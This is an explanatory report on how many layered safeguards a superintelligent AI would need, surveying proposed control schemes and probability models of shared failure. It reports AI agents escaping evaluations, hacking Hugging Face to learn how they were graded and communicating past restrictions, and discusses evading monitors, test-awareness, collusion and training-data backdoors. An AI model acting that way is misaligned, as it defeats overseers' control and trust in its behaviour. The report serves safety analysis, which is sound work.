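# How many safeguards a superintelligent system needs, and how to decide

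## What superintelligence and safeguards mean here

A superintelligent system here means an AI system far more intelligent than any single person, and safeguards are the separate protections built into it. How many safeguards it needs, and how to decide, are design questions in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a superintelligent system, so people working on these questions have to rely on probability models, engineering practice in other dangerous industries, and experiments on weaker AI systems.

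On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026) reported on it the same day in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman propose that developers show they have "sufficient safeguards" in place before they take a model past each of a series of capability thresholds. They don't say how many safeguards would be sufficient, and they accept that applying any such standard will take some judgement.

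Few specialists would rely on a single safeguard, and the plainest reason is how often attackers get past the protections on existing models. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model text written to get around its protections. The review *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries, although the rate had been falling. Those tests involved people attacking models weaker than today's, so they don't directly measure how safeguards would work on a superintelligence. But we can infer that a protection people defeat this often would be unreliable on its own against a system more ingenious than its makers.

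A second safeguard protects against being wrong about the first. A single safeguard would do if it were reliable enough, and a system whose builders had got its goals exactly right would not need to be contained. But nobody can measure that reliability before there is a superintelligent system to test the safeguard on.

### Superintelligence

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which applies the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs have long played better than any person, but they don't meet this definition because they excel in only one domain.

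Bostrom was building on an idea from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965), which described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Much of the worry about superintelligence still comes from an argument that I. J. Good, a British mathematician, made there. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he attached the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Safeguards are for the case where nobody can count on that docility.

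Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, and Bostrom's is usually read the same way, so that superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms every individual human in nearly all cognitive work. Some people have something larger in mind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the petition's wording, which refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each of them or all of them combined. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, described the combined version to CBS News as a system or cluster of systems "smarter than all of humanity together". He said such a system would certainly count as superintelligence, but did not say that nothing less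 would.

Those two bars are far apart, because groups already outperform individuals. An aircraft manufacturer can design and certify an airliner, which no single engineer could do. A commenter in the online discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* pointed out that present-day humanity is already superintelligent compared with one person, and that Bostrom shows little interest in this disparity. For Bostrom, a group counts as a collective superintelligence only if it vastly outperforms every existing cognitive system, including companies, governments and whole sciences.

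Which safeguards make sense depends on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. If it is more capable than any one person but less capable than a well-organised group of ten thousand, people can still check its work by dividing it among specialists and spending months on what the system produced in an hour. If it is smarter than all of humanity together, no group is large enough to check its work this way. The remaining safeguards are those that do not require anyone to out-think it, such as limiting what it can physically reach or getting its goals right before it runs.

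The lower bar is less reassuring than it sounds for two reasons. First, institutions are clever but slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, illustrates this with a shoplifter at the retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person would, and the company's greater intelligence went into the procedures months earlier. If that is right, whatever advantage a human institution has over a fast AI system has to go into the safeguards before the system starts running. Second, Bostrom, in the guide's summary, expects that people could copy digital minds at will. A system that has only just passed the individual bar might therefore not stay below the collective one for long if somebody ran a hundred thousand copies. It is unclear how close that would bring it, because the guide reports a search for measurements of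 how much more intelligent human groups become as they add members, and the search found very little.

As of early December 2026, no system is generally accepted as superintelligent, though the strongest exceed nearly everyone in some areas. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly survey of AI news, *AI #195*, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reported that two organisations that work on Lean, the proof-checking language he used, said the next day that they were confident in the proof. The proof is about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it, according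 to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge had steered the research himself. Other abilities lag. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed only that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found that the model solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out what its user wanted. In September, before the proof was announced, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, which many researchers would dispute. OpenAI's essay still treats superintelligence as a future development. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI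 researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not.

### Safeguards and layers

A safeguard is any measure that people take to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm from an AI system. Houses have similar measures against fire. A cooker that switches itself off helps prevent one, a smoke alarm detects it, an extinguisher can put it out, and a fire door keeps smoke out of the bedrooms.

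A layer is one safeguard, or a group of safeguards that works as a unit, in a set where each is meant to work if the others fail. For example, a smoke alarm needs a charged battery and somebody at home who wakes up, and that person needs an extinguisher, so together these make one layer. A fire door is another layer, because it holds back smoke whether or not anybody wakes. Defence in depth is the practice of relying on several layers instead of one, as a householder does by fitting fire doors despite trusting the alarm.

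A shared failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure, is a single condition that defeats several safeguards at once. If the fire alarm and the sprinkler pump both run off the mains, one electrical fault can start a fire and disable both.

Safeguards also carry a safety tax, which is the performance, money or time that people give up to make a system safer. Fire doors, for example, are a nuisance to people carrying shopping, so they get wedged open. For AI, the tax often falls on useful abilities. Bengio and colleagues observe that strong coding skill is valuable to legitimate users and also useful for cyber attacks, so a developer who limits it also limits the product. The tax can also be time. OpenAI writes that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". This is the company's own account,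 and it includes no figure.

### Trenches, reactors and cheese

Defence in depth began as a military tactic. In the First World War the French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who broke through one line met the next. *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by its historian Thomas Wellock, describes how the idea reached engineering. At Hanford in Washington State, where the wartime Manhattan Project built reactors to make plutonium, the people responsible for safety feared an explosive release of radiation, so they set up several "lines of defense", including sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. If the backup shutdown system failed, they had another that would destroy the reactor to save the operators.

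After the war the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, turned this into a principle for civilian nuclear power. The NRC (2016) traces the principle to a 1957 study of reactor accidents, which held that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". The industry seems to have started using the phrase "defense in depth" in 1958, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

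The NRC's modern formulation of defense-in-depth, reproduced in *Risk Informed and Performance Based Evaluation of Defense-in-depth* (Wallace, Fleming and Afzali, 2018), calls for multiple independent layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". This requires at least two layers but sets no maximum. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people have not always used or defined the term consistently. Wellock records that some post-war experts looked mostly at physical barriers, while others gave equal weight to a reactor's inherent stability and its active shutdown and cooling systems. Any number of layers borrowed from the nuclear industry therefore depends on whose definition was used to count them.

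The picture most people now associate with the idea came out of the same nuclear culture. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin, and James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, added holes to them. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), which reconstructs the episode partly from conversations with both men, credits Rob Lee with suggesting in the early 1990s that the planes looked like slices of Swiss cheese.

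Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article for doctors, gave the Swiss cheese picture its familiar form. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a surgeon or a written procedure. Each has holes, which, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributed some holes to mistakes or violations by people at the controls. Others, which he called latent conditions, are weaknesses that designers and managers built in long before, and they can lie dormant for years. His example of the first kind is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another. It is also a shared failure, because one crew's decisions opened holes in several slices.

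Critics have called Reason's Swiss cheese model simplistic and too general. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it, partly because high-risk industries still use it, and Bengio and colleagues include a version of it for AI. Superintelligence poses a more specific problem for the model. In Reason's account, the holes mostly line up by bad luck. A sufficiently capable system with a reason to get through could search for a moment when they line up, or wait for one, so the chance of an accident would no longer depend on luck alone.

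### Barriers that must all fail, steps that must all succeed

The 1957 study described lines of defence that all had to fail before the public came to harm. In this report, such defences are called barriers. Other protections are sequences of steps, which must all succeed for the protection to work. The smoke alarm layer is made of steps, because if the battery is flat, the alarm won't wake even a light sleeper.

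Adding components makes a set of barriers more reliable and a sequence of steps less reliable. If three barriers each work nine times in ten and fail independently, harm gets through only when all three fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the same three components are steps, they protect only when all three work. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so harm gets through about 27 times in a hundred. A fourth component of the same quality lowers the failure rate to one in ten thousand for barriers but raises it to about 34 in a hundred for steps. The figures are invented and independence is a generous assumption, but the direction holds whenever each component is less than perfect and the failures are independent.

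To tell whether a component is a barrier or a step, suppose that it alone fails. It is a barrier if something else still blocks the harm, and a step if nothing does. AI safeguards are easy to misclassify. For example, a developer might list two safeguards: a monitoring program that flags suspicious behaviour and a human reviewer who decides whether to shut the system down. If the reviewer only looks at what the monitor flags, these are two steps in a single layer, and both fail when the monitor misses the behaviour. Proposals in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, are also sequences of steps, although each added check may look like another barrier.

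A barrier also protects only against the route to harm that it blocks. Bengio and colleagues separate safeguards against misuse by people from safeguards against malfunction by the system itself. A filter that screens users' requests for dangerous topics may not stop a system from taking a harmful action nobody requested. A developer who reports seven safeguards could therefore have six on one route and only one on the other.

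## The layers of protection that have been proposed

Published designs for protecting people from very capable AI systems differ in how many layers they have. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes eight methods in two groups. Google DeepMind proposes two lines of defence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes four layers, and the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also propose four. Some of the difference comes from how authors count, because one can treat as a single layer what another divides into three. The rest reflects disagreement about which protections would keep working as a system became more intelligent.

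### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

Bostrom divides safeguards into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Each group contains four methods, and most later proposals rework one or more of the eight.

The most familiar kind of capability control is boxing, which means cutting the system off from the world. Its builders can leave out network connections and machinery, and they can restrict what it tells people, for instance by letting it answer only yes or no. Boxing depends on people being able to get something useful out of the system without letting it influence them. The physical restrictions should hold fairly well however intelligent the system is, because it can't use a connection that doesn't exist. The restrictions that depend on people should weaken as the system becomes more intelligent, because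 it would probably be better at persuading whoever reads its answers, and it affects the world whenever someone acts on one. Tighter restrictions help, but they greatly reduce the system's usefulness, since it can do little for people if it can say almost nothing.

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, Stock lists precautions that senior researchers urged around the time of a 2023 open letter. They included keeping AI development off outside networks, keeping AI from understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and not letting it write code. Developers have mostly done the opposite, and Stock thinks these precautions "will obviously never happen" because AI companies sell the abilities that the precautions would rule out. That may be too strong for keeping AI development off outside networks. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling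 Them*, Verma (2026) reports that several developers' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, and that the developers then quickly tightened restrictions.

Incentives leave the system able to do harm but make cooperation serve its goals better than harm would. People might withhold a reward it values unless it cooperates, or place it among other powerful agents who would punish it for breaking the rules, much as courts restrain selfish people. This protection should weaken badly as the system grows more powerful, because it works only while the system can't seize the reward or overpower the enforcers. Bostrom noted that a system with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from other agents.

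Stunting means limiting the system's abilities or its information, perhaps by running it on slow hardware. Taken far enough, it caps the system's capability below superintelligence. A narrower kind removes particular knowledge without reducing general intelligence. In their 2025 review, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful topics out of the training data looks more effective against complex skills, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Removing knowledge after training seems less reliable, since researchers have reversed it by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. Both methods should work less well on more intelligent systems, because a system that reasons well enough could work out much of the missing knowledge from what is left. This is an inference, since in the experiments so far people restored the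 knowledge rather than the system working it out.

Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the system down if they find signs of danger, such as a sudden jump in ability or an attempt to reach an outside network. They work only if the danger shows up in something the builders thought to test. A fixed tripwire is likely to become less effective, since a system that works out what it tests for can avoid setting it off. Developers can also undermine a tripwire if, under pressure after a shutdown, they change the system only enough to stop the alarm without fixing the underlying problem.

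A builder could use all four of these methods together, and each might still hold after another failed. Motivation selection doesn't stack in the same way, because its four methods are mostly alternatives:

- Direct specification is writing down the goals or rules that the system should follow.
- Domesticity is giving it modest ambitions, such as only answering questions.
- Indirect normativity is giving it a procedure for finding good values, such as working out what people would want after long reflection, in place of the values themselves.
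- Augmentation is starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent.

Bostrom's eight methods provide at most about five barriers. Four of them limit the system, and each may count as a separate barrier. The other four shape its goals and together count as one, because the system ends up with a single set of goals, and the motivation layer fails if those goals are wrong.

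Good goals, though, are the one protection that greater intelligence might strengthen. Bostrom argued that nearly any capable agent will try to keep its present goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if they change. A system that started with the right goals would then guard them itself, and would also get better at understanding what people meant. By the same argument, a system that started with the wrong goals would guard those. Bostrom concluded that capability control is at best a temporary help, and that people would eventually have to master motivation selection.

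### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Eleven years later, Bostrom's division reappeared in a more practical form in Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. One of its examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, although it has the information to know they are wrong.

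The first of two proposed lines of defence against misalignment is to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals. This has three steps. Human judges get help from AI to assess work they couldn't assess alone, which is called amplified oversight. Developers then use those judgements to train the model. Finally, they work out which tasks need such judgements, so that the good behaviour carries over to situations outside the training. If the judgements are wrong, training passes the mistakes on to the model, and if they cover the wrong tasks, good behaviour may not last outside training. Because these are steps within one layer, they offer less protection than a list of three techniques might suggest.

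In the second line of defence, often called AI control, developers assume that the first has failed. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, the way a bank might treat a clerk who could be working for a gang, so they limit what it can reach and watch what it does. Google DeepMind's plan therefore has two barriers against misalignment. It has at least six kinds of measure against misuse: training the model to refuse, removing dangerous abilities where possible, monitoring users, vetting them, preventing theft of the model, and strengthening society's defences.

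Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, and think AI might speed up AI research. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general ability won't make large jumps when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. If that holds, they can test their methods on each generation of models and repair what breaks, so they conclude that the methods don't need to withstand arbitrarily capable systems. Their plan covers systems about as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work, so their two lines of defence are not a recommended number for a superintelligence.

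They expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap widens, especially when the system works at machine speed, so they want AI to help with it. They think monitoring could benefit from better AI. But the same progress also improves the system being watched, so monitoring gets stronger only if the monitor's ability to spot trouble grows faster than the system's ability to hide it.

Current evidence on that race isn't encouraging. Verma, writing in December 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy nonprofit, argues that detection hasn't kept pace with capability. Shah and colleagues themselves advise caution about training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since it may learn to hide the bad behaviour. Something similar already happens with ordinary training, according to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Paul Christiano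 helped invent the method of training models on human ratings. The introduction to his lectures summarises his view that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

### Layers by stage of development

Developers can also sort safeguards by when they act, as Bengio and colleagues' 2025 review does with four layers. The first is training. The second is the filters and other checks that a company adds when it turns the model into a product, and the third is the tools that trace how people use it after release. The fourth is societal resilience, the wider world's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm. The 2025 review mentions this layer only for completeness, but the full report of February 2026 gives it a chapter.

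The training layer relies heavily on people rating a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that rate well. Bengio and colleagues note that the ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong. This would be worse with a superintelligence, because raters often couldn't tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing. Training can also have unintended effects. Researchers who trained models to write insecure computer code found that the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Outsiders can interfere with training too. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave when it received a particular phrase. Developers often combine several training methods, but Dung and Mai ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how far such methods share the same weaknesses.

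The second layer's filters screen what users ask and what the model produces. They are useful against known kinds of misuse, but they should be weaker against a system that can disguise a harmful answer as a harmless one. Tracing tools, such as hidden watermarks that identify AI-generated material, are even less relevant. People can remove or forge watermarks with fairly simple processing, and even a perfect watermark would only show where a text or picture came from and wouldn't stop a system that was acting on its own.

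Sorting by stage assumes that the developer keeps control of the model from one stage to the next, which often isn't true. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public, and run or alter it without the developer's oversight. Bengio and colleagues put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones. For an open-weight model, the second layer and much of the third exist only if the user keeps them. A developer could honestly report four layers for a model and release it in a form that has closer to two, training and resilience. Users can also undo some of the training.

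Developers also need to know that a layer works before they rely on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in their full report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Greater intelligence should make this worse for every layer that people check by watching how the model behaves, especially training. Training might still give a model good goals, but people would have less reason to believe it had.

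### Control, defence and recovery

Incidents in the summer of 2026 strained several of these layers. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay that tries to reconcile two views of what went wrong. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that fit human intentions, while many security specialists saw a company that had skipped basic precautions.

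Kapoor and Narayanan propose four layers and want policy to support all of them:

- Alignment changes the AI system itself so that it is less likely to do harm.
- Control consists of restrictions from outside the system.
- Downstream defences protect the things that an attacker might target.
- Resilience limits the damage and restores what has broken.

The Hungarian news site Origo, relaying an account by the technology site 9to5Mac, describes what seems to be the same scheme and gives examples. In its version, control includes keeping a system off the open internet and having people supervise it, so that a dangerous decision doesn't automatically become a dangerous action. Resilience includes plans for restoring vital services after a successful attack.

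All four layers apply when a legitimate company's agent goes wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users, who can direct the system as they like, so only two layers apply to them.

They assume that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in it, and they call themselves "cautiously optimistic" about this. They think extra money would now do more good in control than in alignment, which has had most of the attention. One of their arguments is that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They add that control isn't a solved problem and will need new research as agents improve. They also find it somewhat reassuring that the incidents came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

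That is good evidence about the agents of 2026 and weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might hide its traces well. Christiano, by contrast, thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The disagreement is about whether the known control methods would also have held against agents with that ambition. If they would have, control is a strong second barrier. If not, control was adequate only because the agents' goals were fairly limited, and the two barriers were partly the same barrier.

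Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes, among other things, that control without alignment is enough. It also attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". If that summary is fair, their four layers, like Google DeepMind's two, were not meant as a design for superintelligence. The 2026 essay does include alignment as a layer, which removes part of the disagreement.

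Downstream defences could strengthen as AI improves, because defenders can use it too. Kapoor and Narayanan argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. They were free to everyone, including criminals, but became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be stricter screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which helps whether or not an AI was involved. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a time on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. A superintelligence that defenders couldn't match would bring such a period back, possibly permanently. Defenders would then need a comparably capable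 system that they could trust, so this layer would depend on successful alignment.

Of the proposed layers, resilience depends least on out-thinking the system, since a backup or a spare power supply helps whatever caused the failure. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast it with trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Resilience should hold up well as AI becomes more intelligent, but only to a point. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Emergency plans can still help in the first kind of case, and Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for writing them in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study. In the second kind, nobody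 could carry out a recovery plan. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes investing beforehand in reducing what an AI could attack, which would make resilience another barrier rather than a remedy.

Governments have also done least to build this layer, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. It needs many agencies and industries to act together, while restricting a few AI companies needs only one decision. A designer who counts resilience as a layer therefore relies on institutions they don't run.

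### AI systems that guard against other AI systems

Other AI systems might be able to keep up with a superintelligence even if people can't. The most literal version of this idea is the multi-box protocol, which Avraham Yair Negozio proposed in 2025. It keeps several different superintelligences in separate boxes, where they can't communicate with people or directly with one another and can only use a shared register. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned, together with a record of its internal state, and the others check the proof. Each can also ask permission to modify itself, vote on such requests from others, and report hidden messages in what the others submit. A system gains reputation for correct judgements and loses it for wrong ones. It gets out only if its own reputation is high and several others with high reputations vouch for it.

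Negozio argues that systems that can't coordinate on a lie will agree consistently only when each has found the right answer for itself. The protocol assumes that the systems differ from one another, that the boxes are sealed and that each system cares about its reputation. Negozio doesn't try to explain how to create sufficiently different superintelligences, and acknowledges that the scheme would take a lot of computing power.

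The isolation is hard to achieve in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki website to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and those systems were much weaker than a superintelligence. Intelligent agents may not even need a channel to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Isolated superintelligences might likewise settle on the same lie by working out what the others would expect. Greater intelligence should therefore improve both checking and collusion, and nobody knows which would improve faster.

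The multi-box protocol also provides only one layer of protection, even with dozens of boxes, because the boxes and the vetting must both work. If a box leaks, the vetting doesn't matter, and if the vetting passes a dangerous system, people open the box.

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed using a non-agentic system, which they call Scientist AI, as a guardrail for AI agents. It would explain and predict but wouldn't pursue goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

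The guard is one layer around a system that may have others. The design assumes that people can build a powerful predictor without it acquiring goals during training, and that they can describe harm well enough to ask the predictor about it. Bengio and his co-authors expect the guard to improve with scale, because more computing power should bring its probabilities closer to the correct ones. That would be an advantage over safeguards that rely on human judgement. However, Bengio has said publicly that the guard must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches. If the guard can't understand an agent's plan, it might give each separate action in the plan a low harm estimate. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it, and the design alone can't prevent this.

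A related idea is to avoid having a single superintelligent agent at all. The essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes that people apply superintelligent-level abilities through "agency architectures", modelled on how organisations already run large and consequential projects. Such an organisation can have one group draw up a plan and another look for faults in it, so that no one member controls the whole. The protection should hold as long as the members don't work together against the people in charge. The multi-box protocol depends on the same condition.

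In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that many competing AIs, including open-weight ones, are safer than a few under tight control. He wants AIs from different developers to be used to check one another. He also thinks broad access gives defenders the tools to secure their own sites, although he expects software break-ins to get worse before they get better. He favors this approach because he regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. His family left Egypt, then a dictatorship, when he was three.

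Naam's plural AI is a single layer, similar to Bostrom's incentives, in which a system behaves well because other systems could oppose it. It assumes that the AIs differ enough to catch one another's faults and that none gets far ahead of the rest. A commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, doubts the first assumption. The commenter argues that powerful AIs can copy themselves, so a population of them would be much more uniform than a human one, and that if developers fail to align them, they will probably all be misaligned for the same reason. Another participant mostly agreed but thought that deliberate choices of training data could make AIs' values differ. Plural AI also weakens other layers, because developers who release a model's weights give up control over how people use it.

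Superintelligence matters most for the second assumption. Naam said he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". He compares AI to the printing press and the internet, not to nuclear weapons. Competition among roughly equal systems may well hold as they all improve together, but it would weaken sharply if one became a superintelligence well ahead of the others. By Naam's own test, that would be a reason to reconsider.

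The table shows which kinds of layer each proposal includes. Its last row gives the likely effect of rising intelligence, based more on the arguments above than on measurement.

| Proposal | Shaping goals | Limiting abilities | Containment and access limits | Monitoring and shutdown | Checks by other AIs | Defending targets | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's two groups (2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through incentives | No | No |
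| Google DeepMind, against misalignment (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, AI helps human judges | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly, through filters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kapoor and Narayanan's four layers (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-box protocol (2025) | Yes, by self-modification | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail (2025) | Only in the guard | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
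| Plural AI (2026) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **As intelligence rises** | Holds if the goals start out right, but gets harder to check | Weakens | Weakens, with physical separation lasting longest | Weakens unless the monitor keeps pace | Checking and collusion both improve | Depends on the defenders' own AI | Holds while people can still act |

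## How risk falls as safeguards are added

Google DeepMind's plan has two barriers against misalignment, and Bostrom's eight methods amount to about five at most. Whether two or five would be enough depends on how much each barrier reduces the risk. Probability models can give a rough estimate, but the inputs used here are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often any safeguard would fail against a superintelligence.

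### Layers that fail independently

If n independent safeguards each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail and let harm through is pⁿ.

A designer usually needs to work in the other direction, from an acceptable risk to a number of layers. Let T be the risk threshold, the highest probability of harm that the decision-maker will accept. Setting pⁿ equal to T and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln p = ln T, so

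n = ln T / ln p

rounded up to a whole number. For a threshold of one in a million, that comes to 6 layers if each fails one time in ten, 20 if each fails half the time, and 132 if each fails nine times in ten.

The number of layers needed depends much more on the quality of the layers than on the strictness of the threshold. With p at 0.1, tightening the threshold from one in a million to one in a billion raises the number from 6 to 9. If the threshold stays at one in a million but p rises to 0.5, the number goes from 6 to 20. A failure rate of 0.5 is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues reported about that rate for the protections on existing models when skilled attackers had ten tries. At that rate, two independent layers would leave a 25 per cent chance of harm, and five would leave about 3 per cent.

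### Layers that share a cause of failure

These numbers fall so fast because they assume that the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai illustrate how much this matters with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

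Most real sets of safeguards probably lie between the two, and engineers in other industries have long dealt with this. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on shared failures and trace the first guideline for modelling them to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

The simplest tool for this is the beta-factor model, which splits each layer's failures into two parts. A share b comes from causes that defeat every layer at once, such as a flood in the basement where a plant keeps all its pumps. The rest comes from causes peculiar to that layer, such as a worn bearing in one pump. All the layers fail if the shared cause strikes, which has probability bp, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons, which has probability (1 − b)p multiplied by itself n times. Adding the two gives

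risk ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The sum is approximate because it ignores a small correction for cases in which both things happen. Dung and Mai's two cases are b = 0, where the sum reduces to pⁿ, and b = 1, where it equals p however many layers there are.

The table compares independent layers with layers that share some of their failures. Each layer fails one time in ten throughout.

| Layers | Independent (b = 0) | One failure in 100 shared (b = 0.01) | One failure in ten shared (b = 0.1) |
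|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

When one failure in ten is shared by all layers, risk never falls below b times p, or 0.01. Even ten such layers are therefore no better than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. The second layer cuts the risk more than fivefold, the third by about 40 per cent and the fourth by 6 per cent, so whether the fourth is worth adding depends on its cost.

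Risk plateaus because each failure makes it more likely that the cause is one that defeats every layer. In the right-hand column, the second layer fails 10 per cent of the time overall, but 18 per cent of the time when the first has failed (0.0181 divided by 0.1). The third fails 59 per cent of the time when the first two have failed, and the fourth fails 94 per cent of the time when the first three have failed. The last layers therefore mostly face conditions that they can't withstand.

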